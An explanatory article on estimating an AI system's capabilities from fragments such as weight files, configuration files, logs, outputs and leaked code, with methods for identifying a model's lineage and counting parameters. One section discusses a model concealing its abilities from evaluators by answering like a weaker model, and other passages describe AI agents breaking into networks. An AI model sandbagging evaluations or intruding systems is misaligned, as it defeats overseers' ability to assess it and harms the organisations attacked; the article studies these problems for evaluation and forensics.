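# Estimating an AI system's capabilities from partial information such as weights, logs or leaked fragments

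## What a fragment can and cannot show

Estimating an AI system's capabilities from partial information means judging what the system can do from a fragment of it or of its record. A fragment may be a few files of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output), a configuration file, some code, a few outputs, a log of the system's actions or a leaked document about it. A capability is what the system can do when someone competent sets it up and asks, which can be well beyond what it usually does. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to perform at its best elicitation.

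Outside researchers, safety evaluators, incident investigators and governments make such estimates, mostly because they don't have the whole system to test. How much they can learn depends first on which part they have.

### The parts of an AI system

Most current systems are built around a large language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text. A tokeniser cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a whole number. An embedding table turns each number into a vector of length *d*, the model's width. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer first moves information between positions in the text, then processes every position separately. The output matrix *W*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the last vector *h* to give raw scores called logits, *z = Wh*. The model's probability for token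 *i* is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*). The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A model's "size" can mean its total number of parameters (another word for weights) or the number active for any one token, and a fragment may reveal one figure without the other. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, as having 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, of which only 5.1 billion, or about 4%, are active for any one token. The two figures differ because the model uses a design called a mixture of experts. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has a width of 2,880 and 128 sub-networks in each expert block. A small router scores all 128 for each token, and the model uses the four with the highest scores.

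Post-training follows the initial text-prediction stage and shapes the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. It usually changes the same weights rather than adding a separate component. The scaffold, or harness, is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. The last ingredient is the computing budget at use, which is how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers have reason to keep this budget private, because more elaborate sampling raises performance and so gives them a competitive advantage.

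Anyone estimating capabilities has to specify what they are estimating. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, distinguishes the bare model, which the weights determine, from the deployed system, which also includes the prompt template, scaffold, tools and decoding procedure. Most fragments provide much more evidence about one than the other.

| Fragment | What it contains | What it usually lacks |
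|---|---|---|
| All weight files | Embedding, layers and output matrix, with the effects of any post-training | Scaffold, computing budget, sometimes the tokeniser and the code that runs the model |
| Some weight files | Some layers, perhaps the embedding or output matrix | The other layers, and everything missing from a full set |
| Configuration file | Width, number of layers, vocabulary size, number of experts | The learned numbers |
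| Outputs | Samples of the whole system's behaviour, sometimes with token probabilities | The internals, often the prompt and settings |
| Log or transcript | Actions, tool calls and results over some period | Unrecorded attempts, often the model's identity |
| Scaffold code | Tools, instructions, control loop | The model |
| Leaked document | Claims about size, scores or cost | Anything to check the claims against |

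Even a full set of weight files may not run without the model's code. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant noted that a weight file contains at least a list of arrays and their sizes, probably with useful names. Another guessed that rebuilding the missing code could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how novel the architecture is, but thought that someone who stole the weights would likely get important parts of the code too.

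Two leaks at the AI company Anthropic in March 2026 produced fragments of the opposite kind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that about 500,000 lines of code from the coding tool Claude Code had become public, without the weights of the model inside it. At least some of the tool's capabilities come from that code, but a reader of it would still have to guess at the rest. Days earlier, draft blog posts about an unreleased model had leaked. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes their claim of "dramatically higher scores" than the company's best model at the time. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and called it a step change, but outsiders' only evidence of its capabilities was the developer's own statements.

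### Who works from fragments

Finlayson (2026), in *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, sorts models into fully open ones (weights, data and training code all public), open-weight ones, and closed ones, which let outsiders send text and get text back. For closed models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access allows only queries. Gray-box access adds a partial view, such as the model's written reasoning or its token probabilities, and white-box access covers the weights, activations and architecture. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, logs and documentation. The developer largely decides which of these a third party gets.

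Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that external evaluators typically have limited access to the model, limited and often unverifiable information, and days rather than weeks to work; two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Bucknall and colleagues observe that a developer could also swap versions between the evaluation and the public release, and without a credible identifier the evaluator would not know.

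When an AI agent broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events. They used it to reconstruct the timeline and guess at the type of harness, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that they did not know which model had powered the agents. The developer, OpenAI, took ten days to tell them, according to James (2026) in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. The outside investigation that followed was also narrow. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven pre-agreed questions, unable to query the main model involved. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has since said that a thorough inquiry would need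 the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and a way to search the training data.

Governments assessing foreign models benefit greatly from open-weight releases because they can run the models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it lagged the frontier by about eight months. Unreleased models are harder to judge, and officials rely on indirect evidence about them. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked remarks in which DeepSeek's chief executive said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. These figures help in estimating what the company can build next, but they are only loosely related to what its present models can do.

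More access would not solve all of these problems. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how much access they had to the target model's internals, how many queries they could make, and how large they were. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring a classifier's bias between two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer who reports the model's answer to a different input. The study did not test capability estimation, so these trade-offs may not carry over to it. Still, an evaluator who has every weight file but lacks the computing power to run the model is not much better off than one who has only a few of the files.

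### From the fragment to the system

Estimating capabilities from a fragment normally takes four steps. The estimator asks which model or family the fragment comes from, how large that model is, what a model of that size and training can probably do, and what the whole system can do given its scaffold and computing budget. If the source is firmly identified as an unaltered, well-known public model, the model's size and test scores are already on record, and only the last step remains uncertain. For an unreleased model, the estimator has to go through all four.

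Errors accumulate along the way. If each link holds with probability 0.9 given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain holds with probability 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.66. For numerical errors, suppose that a test score rises with the logarithm of size *N*, so that *y = a + b* log<sub>10</sub> *N*. The variance of the final estimate is then, if the errors are independent,

σ<sub>y</sub>² = *b*²σ<sub>N</sub>² + σ<sub>fit</sub>² + σ<sub>sys</sub>²

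where σ<sub>N</sub> is the error in log size, σ<sub>fit</sub> the scatter of real models around the line, and σ<sub>sys</sub> the uncertainty about scaffold and budget. Take some made-up values: ten points of score per tenfold increase in size, a size estimate good to about a factor of two (σ<sub>N</sub> = 0.3), a scatter of six points and a system uncertainty of eight. The total comes to 10.4 points. Learning the size exactly would bring it down only to 10.0, so effort spent on refining the size would be mostly wasted.

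The formula doesn't account for errors that share a cause or for misidentifying the model. Errors that share a cause don't partly cancel the way independent errors do, and they can easily arise when one wrong assumption about the architecture affects both the size estimate and the performance estimate. Misidentifying the model is worse, because every later step may be sound and still describe a different model.

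### Why a success counts for more than a failure

In an invented case, a company discovers that an AI agent has been active in its network. Its investigators find a rented server holding two of the model's nine weight files and six hours of logs from an operation that seems to have lasted three days. In the logs, the agent breaks into a web server on its thirty-first attempt, and the investigators confirm the break-in from the web server itself. The agent also works on the payroll database for twenty minutes and gives up. The logs contain no phishing emails.

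The break-in shows that this model, in this scaffold and given at least thirty-one attempts, can get into a server of that kind. It does not show how reliably the model can do so or how much a human operator helped. The failure on the database shows far less, because the operator may have set a time limit, a tool may have been missing, or the agent may have returned on the second day and succeeded. Phishing may be absent because nobody asked for it.

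Bayes' rule quantifies this difference. Let *e* be the chance that a system able to do the task would leave a success in the recovered record, and *f* the chance that a system unable to do it would appear to succeed anyway, for example because a human typed the decisive command. A success multiplies the odds that the system has the ability by *e/f*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *e*)/(1 − *f*). Suppose the investigators start at even odds on the database, with *e* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.01. A success would have raised the probability to 95%, but the failure lowers it only to 45%. Checking a success against independent evidence makes it more informative by lowering *f*. A failure becomes informative only as *e* rises. If the test were so thorough that a capable system would pass it 95% of the time, the same failure would lower the probability to about 5%.

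Evaluators rarely know *e*, and they have badly overestimated it before. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. With a different scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds, and that failing to elicit an ability is not on its own strong evidence that the model lacks it. This is surely right for a six-hour log, but it seems too strong for a long, well-funded test of a model that nobody suspects of hiding anything, since *e* may be fairly high there.

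Concealment is the harder problem. Mahran models every agent, including evaluators, by the distinctions it can draw between inputs. A model that can draw all its evaluator's distinctions and more can ignore the extra ones and answer like a weaker model, provided it knows how the evaluator perceives. A weaker model cannot imitate a stronger one this way, because it must give the same answer to inputs it cannot tell apart, and an evaluator who can tell them apart and tries both will see the mistake. Testing can therefore establish the minimum a model can distinguish, but not the maximum unless the model cooperates. The theorem concerns an idealised evaluator and exact imitation, and a model may draw the distinctions a task requires and still fail at it. Real models may also conceal their abilities clumsily. In the formula, though, a model that conceals well brings *e* close to zero however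 hard the evaluators try, and they may still believe that *e* is high.

### Three different questions

"What can the system do?" can mean three things. A lower bound is the least the system can do, given what somebody has verified. An upper bound is the most it could do within a stated limit on effort, which is needed because further training can add abilities. A best estimate is the most likely level given all the evidence, including what similar systems can do.

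In the invented case, the lower bound is that the system can carry out one kind of break-in within thirty-one attempts. If the two weight files match a known public model, the best estimate starts from that model's published results, adjusted for the scaffold. The upper bound has to allow for a better scaffold, a larger budget and perhaps extra training on hacking. Losing the record of another hour of failed attempts would not change the lower bound and might shift the best estimate slightly, but every unknown part of the system raises the upper bound.

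Lower bounds also need care. Barnett and Thiergart note that a system that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions should do about as well on further questions from that set, but that real tasks do not come from such sets. Upper bounds are more contentious. Charnock and colleagues hold that evaluators can better understand potential upper bounds by querying a version of the model that does not refuse requests. This is compatible with the sceptical view if it means that such queries reduce uncertainty without guaranteeing an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that evaluators can, in principle, set an upper bound on misuse if they are better than any likely attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. That reasoning does not cover a system acting on its own, which might use abilities its evaluators never found.

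Which answer an estimator should give depends on the decision it will inform. A prosecutor who has to prove what the agent did needs the lower bound. An official comparing two countries' models needs the best estimate, such as CAISI's figure of eight months. The company rebuilding its network most needs the upper bound, assuming as much effort as its likely attackers could put in, even though its two weight files and six hours of logs give the least information about that bound.

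## Establishing which model a fragment comes from

Identification comes first because every later estimate depends on it. In the invented case, the investigators would have a starting point if the two weight files came from a public model, even an altered copy, but they would have nothing to estimate if the files were fakes.

### Matching weights

The quickest check on a weight file is to compare the names and shapes of its arrays with those of public models, but the result is weak evidence of origin because anyone can change the names and many models share the same shapes. For example, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) covers 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B, including six trained separately from scratch.

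The values of the weights are more informative. Two training runs that start from different random numbers will not end with the same billions of values, so an exact match means that one model is a copy of the other. More often the values are close but not equal, because someone has fine-tuned the model (trained it further, usually on narrower data) or quantised it (stored its numbers at lower precision so that it takes less memory and computation to run). The raw distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to whether the models are related, as earlier researchers found that related models were sometimes further apart than unrelated ones.

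Zhu and colleagues get around this by using the order of a network's hidden units. Each layer has thousands of these units in the part that processes positions separately. Their order is arbitrary, because reordering them along with their connections doesn't change the output. A model's particular order comes from its random starting values, and ordinary further training preserves it. Two models with similar units in the same places therefore very probably share a starting point.

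The test begins from the hypothesis that the two models are unrelated. The investigator measures the similarity *s*<sub>0</sub> between them, shuffles the hidden units of one model *T* times, and measures the similarity *s<sub>t</sub>* after each shuffle. Then

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with *s<sub>t</sub>* ≥ *s*<sub>0</sub>) / (*T* + 1)

is the probability of seeing a similarity this high by chance. With 99 shuffles it cannot fall below 0.01. A faster version pairs each of the *h* units in a layer of one model with a similar unit in the other, calls the position of unit *i*'s partner π(*i*), and computes the rank correlation

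*r* = 1 − 6 Σ<sub>i</sub> (π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

This is close to 1 if the units line up and close to 0 if the models are unrelated. Each layer gives a *p*-value, and a standard formula (Fisher's method) combines them.

The 21 models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, and the tests identified all 69. The faster version of the test gave *p*-values too small for a computer to store as ordinary numbers. The tests still detected the relationship after further training, even for Llemma, a mathematics model that started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. CodeLlama is a descendant of Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than did those of Amber, an unrelated model.

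The faster version can compare stored weights one layer at a time, so two files out of nine would probably be enough. The result would cover only the layers in those files, though, and a model's layers can have different origins. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, takes only some of its layers from the public model Mistral-7B.

Someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat these tests by shuffling its hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues built a second test around two weight matrices that have to be reordered together. It pairs up the units using each matrix separately and checks whether the two pairings agree. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but its output behaved as a *p*-value should on 141 pairs of unrelated models, and it still detected a copy after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 blocks of hidden units with a newly trained one. It also didn't mistake two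 models trained on the same data from different random starts for copies. The test needs the units' activations, which the researchers obtained by running text through the whole model, so it suits a complete set of weights better than a fragment.

The best-known case is "miqu", a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. When Zhu and colleagues later compared it with Llama 2-70B, the *p*-value was again too small to store, while two other models with the same architecture gave values above 0.5. Miqu was therefore related to Llama 2, but the test can't show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. It also doesn't measure how much Mistral's own training had added, so Llama 2's scores were only a starting point for judging miqu. The test also treats a model trained to imitate another's outputs as unrelated to it, even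 though the two may have similar abilities.

### Matching outputs

If investigators don't have the weights but can still send questions to the unknown model, they can compare its answers with those of known models. A log doesn't allow this because it contains only answers to questions already asked.

The simplest case is an endpoint (an online service that runs a model) whose operator says which model it is running. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check such claims by sending the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy of the model. They count the positions at which two completions have the same token or character. If *A*<sub>PP</sub> is the average agreement between two reference completions, *A*<sub>QQ</sub> between two endpoint completions and *A*<sub>PQ</sub> between one of each, the distance is

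*D* = *A*<sub>PP</sub> + *A*<sub>QQ</sub> − 2*A*<sub>PQ</sub>

If both sources run the same model with the same settings, *D* should be about zero. To see how large *D* gets by chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle completions between the two sets. With about ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had released. One provider's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

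*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less success with the method. The test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is the false-alarm rate it allows. The same model could also look quite different when run on different software, even at a reputable provider. A deviation is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove substitution. Passing the test is stronger evidence that the model wasn't replaced entirely than that it wasn't quantised. *D* also doesn't measure lost ability very well, since it explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints on a set of programming problems.

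When nobody has said which model is running, the investigator needs a method that compares many candidates. Asking the model is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found only one model that could give its exact version, and several gave the wrong developer, usually because their makers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models. Wrong answers can still help tell models apart, so "Who created you?" was a useful question. LLMmap sends eight queries, including questions of this kind, harmful requests and deliberately garbled text, and a small neural network classifies the replies. It identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, even when the hidden instructions and sampling settings varied.

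That accuracy doesn't carry over to altered models. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) tested several methods at picking the parents of 22 models, whose parentage was documented, from up to 19 candidates each. LLMmap got 5 right, the test from Gao and colleagues got 14, and a method that reads a model's internal activations got 15. LLMmap's makers designed it to recognise versions rather than parents, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. The method Zeng and colleagues propose got all 22. It makes 13 small edits to each of 971 multiple-choice questions and compares how the probabilities of the four answers shift. It needs more than 13,000 queries per model and an endpoint that reveals those probabilities. The test was also small, and the method's inventors chose the 22 models themselves. They caution that a high similarity score doesn't prove descent.

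### Shared mistakes and shared tokenisers

Investigators have no reference weights for closed models, and often no probabilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which is mainly about estimating model size, suggests comparing models' mistakes. Two separately trained models may both know when a famous bridge opened, but they are unlikely to invent the same wrong year for an obscure one. Li asks both models 400 questions about rare facts and excludes any that either model gets right or refuses to answer. The hallucination similarity is the share of the remaining questions on which the models give the same wrong answer.

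Pairs of models from different companies had a median similarity of zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5-pro, which Li takes to be the same weights run differently, scored 0.56. Li uses such cases to set two thresholds. A score of 0.30 or more suggests shared weights if the two models' correct answers also overlap heavily, and a score of 0.10 to 0.30 suggests a common ancestor. A lower score suggests that a model was retrained from scratch or on a substantially changed base.

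These thresholds are rough, because the comparisons within model families rest on only 7 to 71 shared failures. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, for instance, gave no identical wrong answers across 15 shared failures, which puts them in the "retrained" group. But a true rate of 0.18 would produce no matches in 15 about one time in twenty. High scores can mislead too. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored between 0.36 and 0.50 against four models from different companies, and it can't share weights with all of them. Li thinks its makers probably trained it on a mixture of other models' outputs.

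The tokeniser is another clue. Developers often change it when they train a new base model (the model before post-training) and usually keep it when they only train an existing one further. Many services report how many tokens a text used, so an outsider can compare tokenisers without seeing them. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute sent twelve short texts to several models for *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same counts as one another, and so did Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5. The researchers suspect that each group shares a base model, but note that a company can train a new base model with an old tokeniser.

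Identical token counts are weaker evidence of a shared base if companies often reuse a tokeniser for new base models. If they did so for half of their new bases and always kept the tokeniser for further training, identical counts would raise the probability of a shared base from 50% to only 67%. Li's results also suggest different bases for part of the OpenAI series, since every step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 falls in the "retrained" group. Both findings would be correct if OpenAI had trained a new base with the old tokeniser, but heavy post-training might also explain Li's results by changing which wrong answers the models give.

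The dispute may not matter much for estimating capability. Goworek and colleagues asked models to write out, number by number, the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. The only network they got from GPT-5.2 scored 3.5, while the three from Astra scored between 307 and 550. If the two models do share a base, much about an unknown model's abilities would remain unknown even after its base was identified.

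### Checking documents

A leaked or secondhand document can name a model and give its size without containing any part of the model. In spring 2026, a page by Lao Guo's Learning Space, *What's Inside GPT‑6's 'Spud' Release?*, said OpenAI had released GPT-6 on 14 April with 5–6 trillion parameters. It also gave prices, test scores and a description of the architecture. OpenAI had made no such release, and the first GPT-6 model, Astra, came out in September.

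The page had several warning signs. Many of the scores were approximate ("~90%+"), and some of the most striking figures were labelled as unverified. The original source was behind a sign-in, and a notice at the bottom described the article as a summary of material from elsewhere. The page said that about a tenth of the parameters were active for each token, and it correctly gave that tenth as 500–600 billion. But a writer could easily make invented numbers consistent, so their consistency is hardly evidence that they are real.

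Corroboration has to come from a source the document's author doesn't control. Ten websites that copied a figure from the same post provide no more evidence than one. If the model has supposedly been released, the claim is easy to check. The page said existing customers only needed to change the model's name in their requests, so one of them could have tried it. If the model is unreleased, the developer may confirm that the document is genuine, as Anthropic did with the Claude Mythos drafts, or a weight file may turn up with the tensor shapes the document describes.

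### When nothing matches

If the model is new, these methods can only rule out candidates. A weight test that finds no relation to any public model doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse than those models. LLMmap's standard classifier will name one of its 42 model versions even if none is correct. Another form of LLMmap compares a model's replies with an expandable database and may detect that no entry matches, but that doesn't reveal the new model's size or ability either.

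An unknown model may be much more or less capable than the known model it most resembles. Gao and colleagues measured the distances between the outputs of 13 models and found that models from the same family resembled each other more than models of the same size did. Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B were one of the hardest pairs for their test to tell apart, even though the larger model has almost nine times as many parameters.

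## Reading size and architecture from weight files, configuration files and code

An estimator can usually work out a model's size from its files, even if the model matches no known one. To count the parameters, the estimator multiplies together the dimensions of each weight array and adds up the results. The count is exact if the set of files is complete, and it can still be close with only a few of them.

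### What the files contain

A configuration file is a short text file that specifies the network the software should build. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* repository, this file is 377 bytes, alongside about 65 gigabytes of weights. A fuller version, which Hugging Face hosts with a model derived from gpt-oss, lists the number of layers, attention heads, key-value heads and experts, and how many experts process each token. It also gives the longest text the model accepts (131,072 tokens) and lists the parts kept at higher numerical precision. The fields shown don't include the total number of parameters, but an estimator can calculate it.

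Weight files in the common safetensors format begin with eight bytes that give the length of a header, according to the format's documentation on docs.rs. The header lists each array's name, numerical type, shape and position in the file. The arrays' values come after the header, so an interrupted download tends to keep the part an estimator needs most. The header also shows how much of a cut-off file is missing, because the format's docs.rs error list specifies that the last position in the header must be the end of the file. A piece from the middle of a file is much less useful because it contains only numbers, with no indication of where one array stops and the next begins.

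Developers usually split a large model into several files, called shards, and add an index. The index lists every array in the model by name, along with the shard that holds it, and normally gives the total size in bytes. The index for gpt-oss-120b is 37.8 kilobytes. Array names usually include a layer number, so someone with the index and a single shard can count all the layers, including those in the missing shards. The index doesn't give the arrays' shapes, but these are mostly the same from layer to layer, so the header of a shard with one complete layer supplies the shapes for the rest. Some mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they begin with a few ordinary layers, but their array names normally show this.

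Even without the index, a shard's filename often includes the total number of shards, as in "00003-of-00007". In the invented case, the investigators could tell from the filenames that they have two of nine files.

### Counting the parameters of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a good test of the method because its size is public. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* gives a width of *d* = 2,880, *L* = 36 layers, *E* = 128 experts per layer, *H* = 64 attention heads of size *a* = 64, *K* = 8 key-value heads and a vocabulary of *V* = 201,088 tokens.

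Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, has four matrices. The query and output matrices each connect the width to all 64 heads (2,880 × 4,096), and the key and value matrices each connect it to the 8 key-value heads (2,880 × 512). Together, the four matrices have 26.5 million parameters per layer, or 0.96 billion across all 36 layers.

An expert has three matrices of size *d* × *m*, where *m* is its inner width. The card doesn't list *m*, but the total parameter count it gives for the experts implies that *m* is also 2,880. Each expert then has 24.9 million parameters, and the model's 4,608 experts have 114.7 billion in total.

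The embedding table and the output matrix each have one row of 2,880 numbers per token, or 1.16 billion parameters together. The whole sum is

*N* ≈ *L*[3*dmE* + 2*da*(*H* + *K*)] + 2*Vd* ≈ 116.8 billion

The formula leaves out about 54 million parameters, such as the routers and the constants that the layers add to their results. Including them brings the total to 116,829,156,672, which matches the figure on NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 120B* page for a full copy of the model in 615 arrays.

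To count active parameters, the estimator includes only the 4 experts, out of 128, that process each token. OpenAI also leaves out the embedding table, because the model looks up only one row of it at a time, and gets 5.13 billion. NVIDIA's catalogue page *gpt oss 120b* (2025) gives 5.7 billion. The difference matches the size of the embedding table, so NVIDIA probably included it.

Secondary sources can also be wrong. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an evaluation of the two gpt-oss models, describes the larger one as having 8 active experts, which would mean 8.7 billion active parameters. The model card, the configuration and OpenAI's launch post all contradict this. The weights can't settle such a disagreement, because their shapes show how many experts there are but not how many the software uses. The router, for example, has one row of weights for each of the 128 experts.

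### The configuration that leaked early

Outsiders had most of these figures before the release. *Leak suggests OpenAI's open-source AI model release is imminent* (Daws, 2025) reported on 1 August 2025, four days before the release, that developers had found repositories with "gpt-oss" in their names. TAO Daily, which reposted the article, adds that someone had since deleted the repositories, that the accounts included some belonging to OpenAI staff, and that a leaked configuration file showed 128 experts with four in use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) used the leak in a demonstration. Asked how many experts it had, the model searched the web until it found an article that correctly gave 36 layers, 128 experts and four active experts.

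People were less accurate about details that weren't in the file. In a Hacker News discussion of the leak, one commenter stated that the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, was dense, meaning that every token passes through all of its weights, but it has 32 experts per layer. Another guessed that the larger model would need about one byte of memory per weight, but it needs a little over half a byte.

### What happens when pieces are missing

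The table shows how much the estimate widens when parts of the gpt-oss-120b record are missing. The limits on layers and experts are assumptions, and looser limits would widen the estimate further.

| What the estimator has | What is missing | Sizes that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One complete layer and the vocabulary matrices | Number of layers (24 to 96) | 78 to 310 billion |
| One expert, the number of layers and the shapes of everything else except the router | Number of experts per layer (8 to 256) | 9 to 232 billion |
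| Total file size of 65.2 GB | Numerical precision (4 to 32 bits) | 16 to 130 billion |
| All the weights, without configuration or code | Experts used per token (1 to 8) | 116.8 billion in total, 2.4 to 8.7 billion active |

A missing layer count is often the easiest gap to narrow. If the array names show that the recovered layer is number 30, counting from zero, the model has at least 31 layers. The size and number of the shards narrow the count further. A layer of gpt-oss-120b takes up about 1.75 GB, so a 10.5 GB file has room for six. If the file's name marks it as one of seven, and we assume that only the last could be smaller, the model would have roughly 36 to 42 layers and 117 to 136 billion parameters. Without the file name, the estimate would be much wider, at 78 to 310 billion parameters.

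A single expert gives much less information about a model's total size. The experts and attention matrices in gpt-oss-20b have the same shapes as those in gpt-oss-120b, and the vocabulary is the same size. The smaller model has only 24 layers and 32 experts per layer, as the copy of its configuration on Hugging Face also shows. One expert's 24.9 million weights could therefore come from a model with 20.9 billion parameters or one with 116.8 billion. If the estimator knew neither count and allowed the full ranges in the table, the total could be anywhere from 7 billion to 615 billion. This situation should be uncommon, because many files store all the experts in a layer as one array whose shape includes their number, and the router would also give that number.

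### File size and precision

File size is the figure most likely to survive in a log or a secondhand report. If a file has *S* bytes and stores each parameter in *b* bits on average, the number of parameters is

*N* = 8*S*/*b*

Training software commonly uses 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, 65.2 GB would hold only 33 billion parameters, less than a third of the true number. OpenAI stores the experts in the MXFP4 format, which uses four bits per weight plus an eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, an average of 4.25 bits per weight. The rest of the model stays at 16 bits. The whole model therefore averages about 4.47 bits per parameter, which gives the correct total. Assuming 4.25 bits for every parameter would overestimate the total by about 5%.

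The header normally gives the precision, but someone who only multiplies out the array shapes can miscount the parameters in a low-precision model. Software often packs two four-bit weights into one byte and lists each byte as one element of the array. Counting each stored element of gpt-oss-120b as a parameter would give about 63 billion. The configuration names the format, so checking it would reveal the mistake.

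A folder's size is a less reliable guide to parameter count than a file's. The whole *gpt-oss-120b* repository is 196 GB, three times the size of the model, because it holds different versions of the weights in separate subfolders. Someone who assumed that the folder held one model at 4.25 bits per parameter would estimate 369 billion parameters. The number of shards is also little help by itself, because people divide models up differently. OpenAI's original version has 7 shards, one repackaged copy on Hugging Face has 13, and NVIDIA's 16-bit version has 73.

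Confusing GB with GiB causes a smaller error. A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB, so the model card's 60.8 GiB and the file listing's total of about 65.2 GB are the same size.

### What shapes leave out

Two different designs can have weight matrices of the same shape. A matrix that maps the model's width to 4,096 numbers could serve 64 attention heads of size 64 or 32 heads of size 128. The parameter count would be the same, but software that divided the heads wrongly would produce nonsense. In gpt-oss-120b, each layer also has an array with one extra learned number per head, and its 64 entries show that there are 64 heads of size 64.

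The activation function, the fixed mathematical operation that a network applies between its matrices, is harder to recover because it has no weights of its own. A participant in *How useful could stolen AI model weights be* suggested trying each standard function to see which gave the best test results. That could work if the developer used a standard one throughout. But the gpt-oss models use a version of a common function, SwiGLU, that OpenAI calls unconventional because it limits extreme values and adds an extra connection. Someone who tried only the standard version would be running a slightly different model and might mistake its poorer results for the model's real ability. Another participant said that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing the model and a faulty implementation to start from.

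Model code, which carries out these operations, would answer such questions but wouldn't show what the model had learned. For example, OpenAI further trained copies of gpt-oss-120b on biology and hacking to see how dangerous they could become. A copy trained this way can have the same configuration, shapes and file size as the original.

### Leaked application code

Application code is a different kind of evidence because it describes the scaffold around the model. One example is the Claude Code leak of March 2026, which VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) traces to a 59.8 MB source map in version 2.1.88. Anthropic had published that version on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. A source map is a debugging file that links a program's compressed code to the readable original. This one exposed 1,900 files, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

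The leak perhaps gave estimators less new information than these numbers suggest. Gaugr, a software company's blog, notes that anyone could already download the compressed program and read it with some effort. The source map added the original comments and variable names. Estimators can download and read many other applications in the same way, without waiting for a leak.

Scaffold code shows which tools the model can call, what permission it needs, and how the program handles a session too long for the model to read at once. These details affect what the system can do. OpenAI warns, for example, that gpt-oss performs best only with the correct message format, and that in long conversations the software should remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns. An evaluator who has the real scaffold can run tests in it, and a failure there is better evidence that the system can't do a task than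 a failure in a makeshift substitute.

Leaked code can also reveal plans. Readers of the Claude Code source found an unreleased autonomous mode called Kairos, and Doolpa's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code's Full Source Code via npm* (2026) reports references to unreleased "Capybara" models. Such a name suggests that a model existed or was planned, but doesn't reveal its size, architecture or test scores. Unfinished features may not work, and some of the code may be there to mislead. *Undercover mode, decoy tools, and a 3,167-line function*, a developer's account of reading the source, reports that the code includes decoy tools against distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Listing every tool named in the code could therefore overstate what the program can do.

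The code also doesn't show how well a model uses the tools. The same scaffold can run very different models. One of the Hacker News commenters was using Claude Code with Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the investigators in the invented case found a copy of Claude Code on the rented server, they would learn a lot about the agent's tools, but they couldn't assume that the model was Claude.

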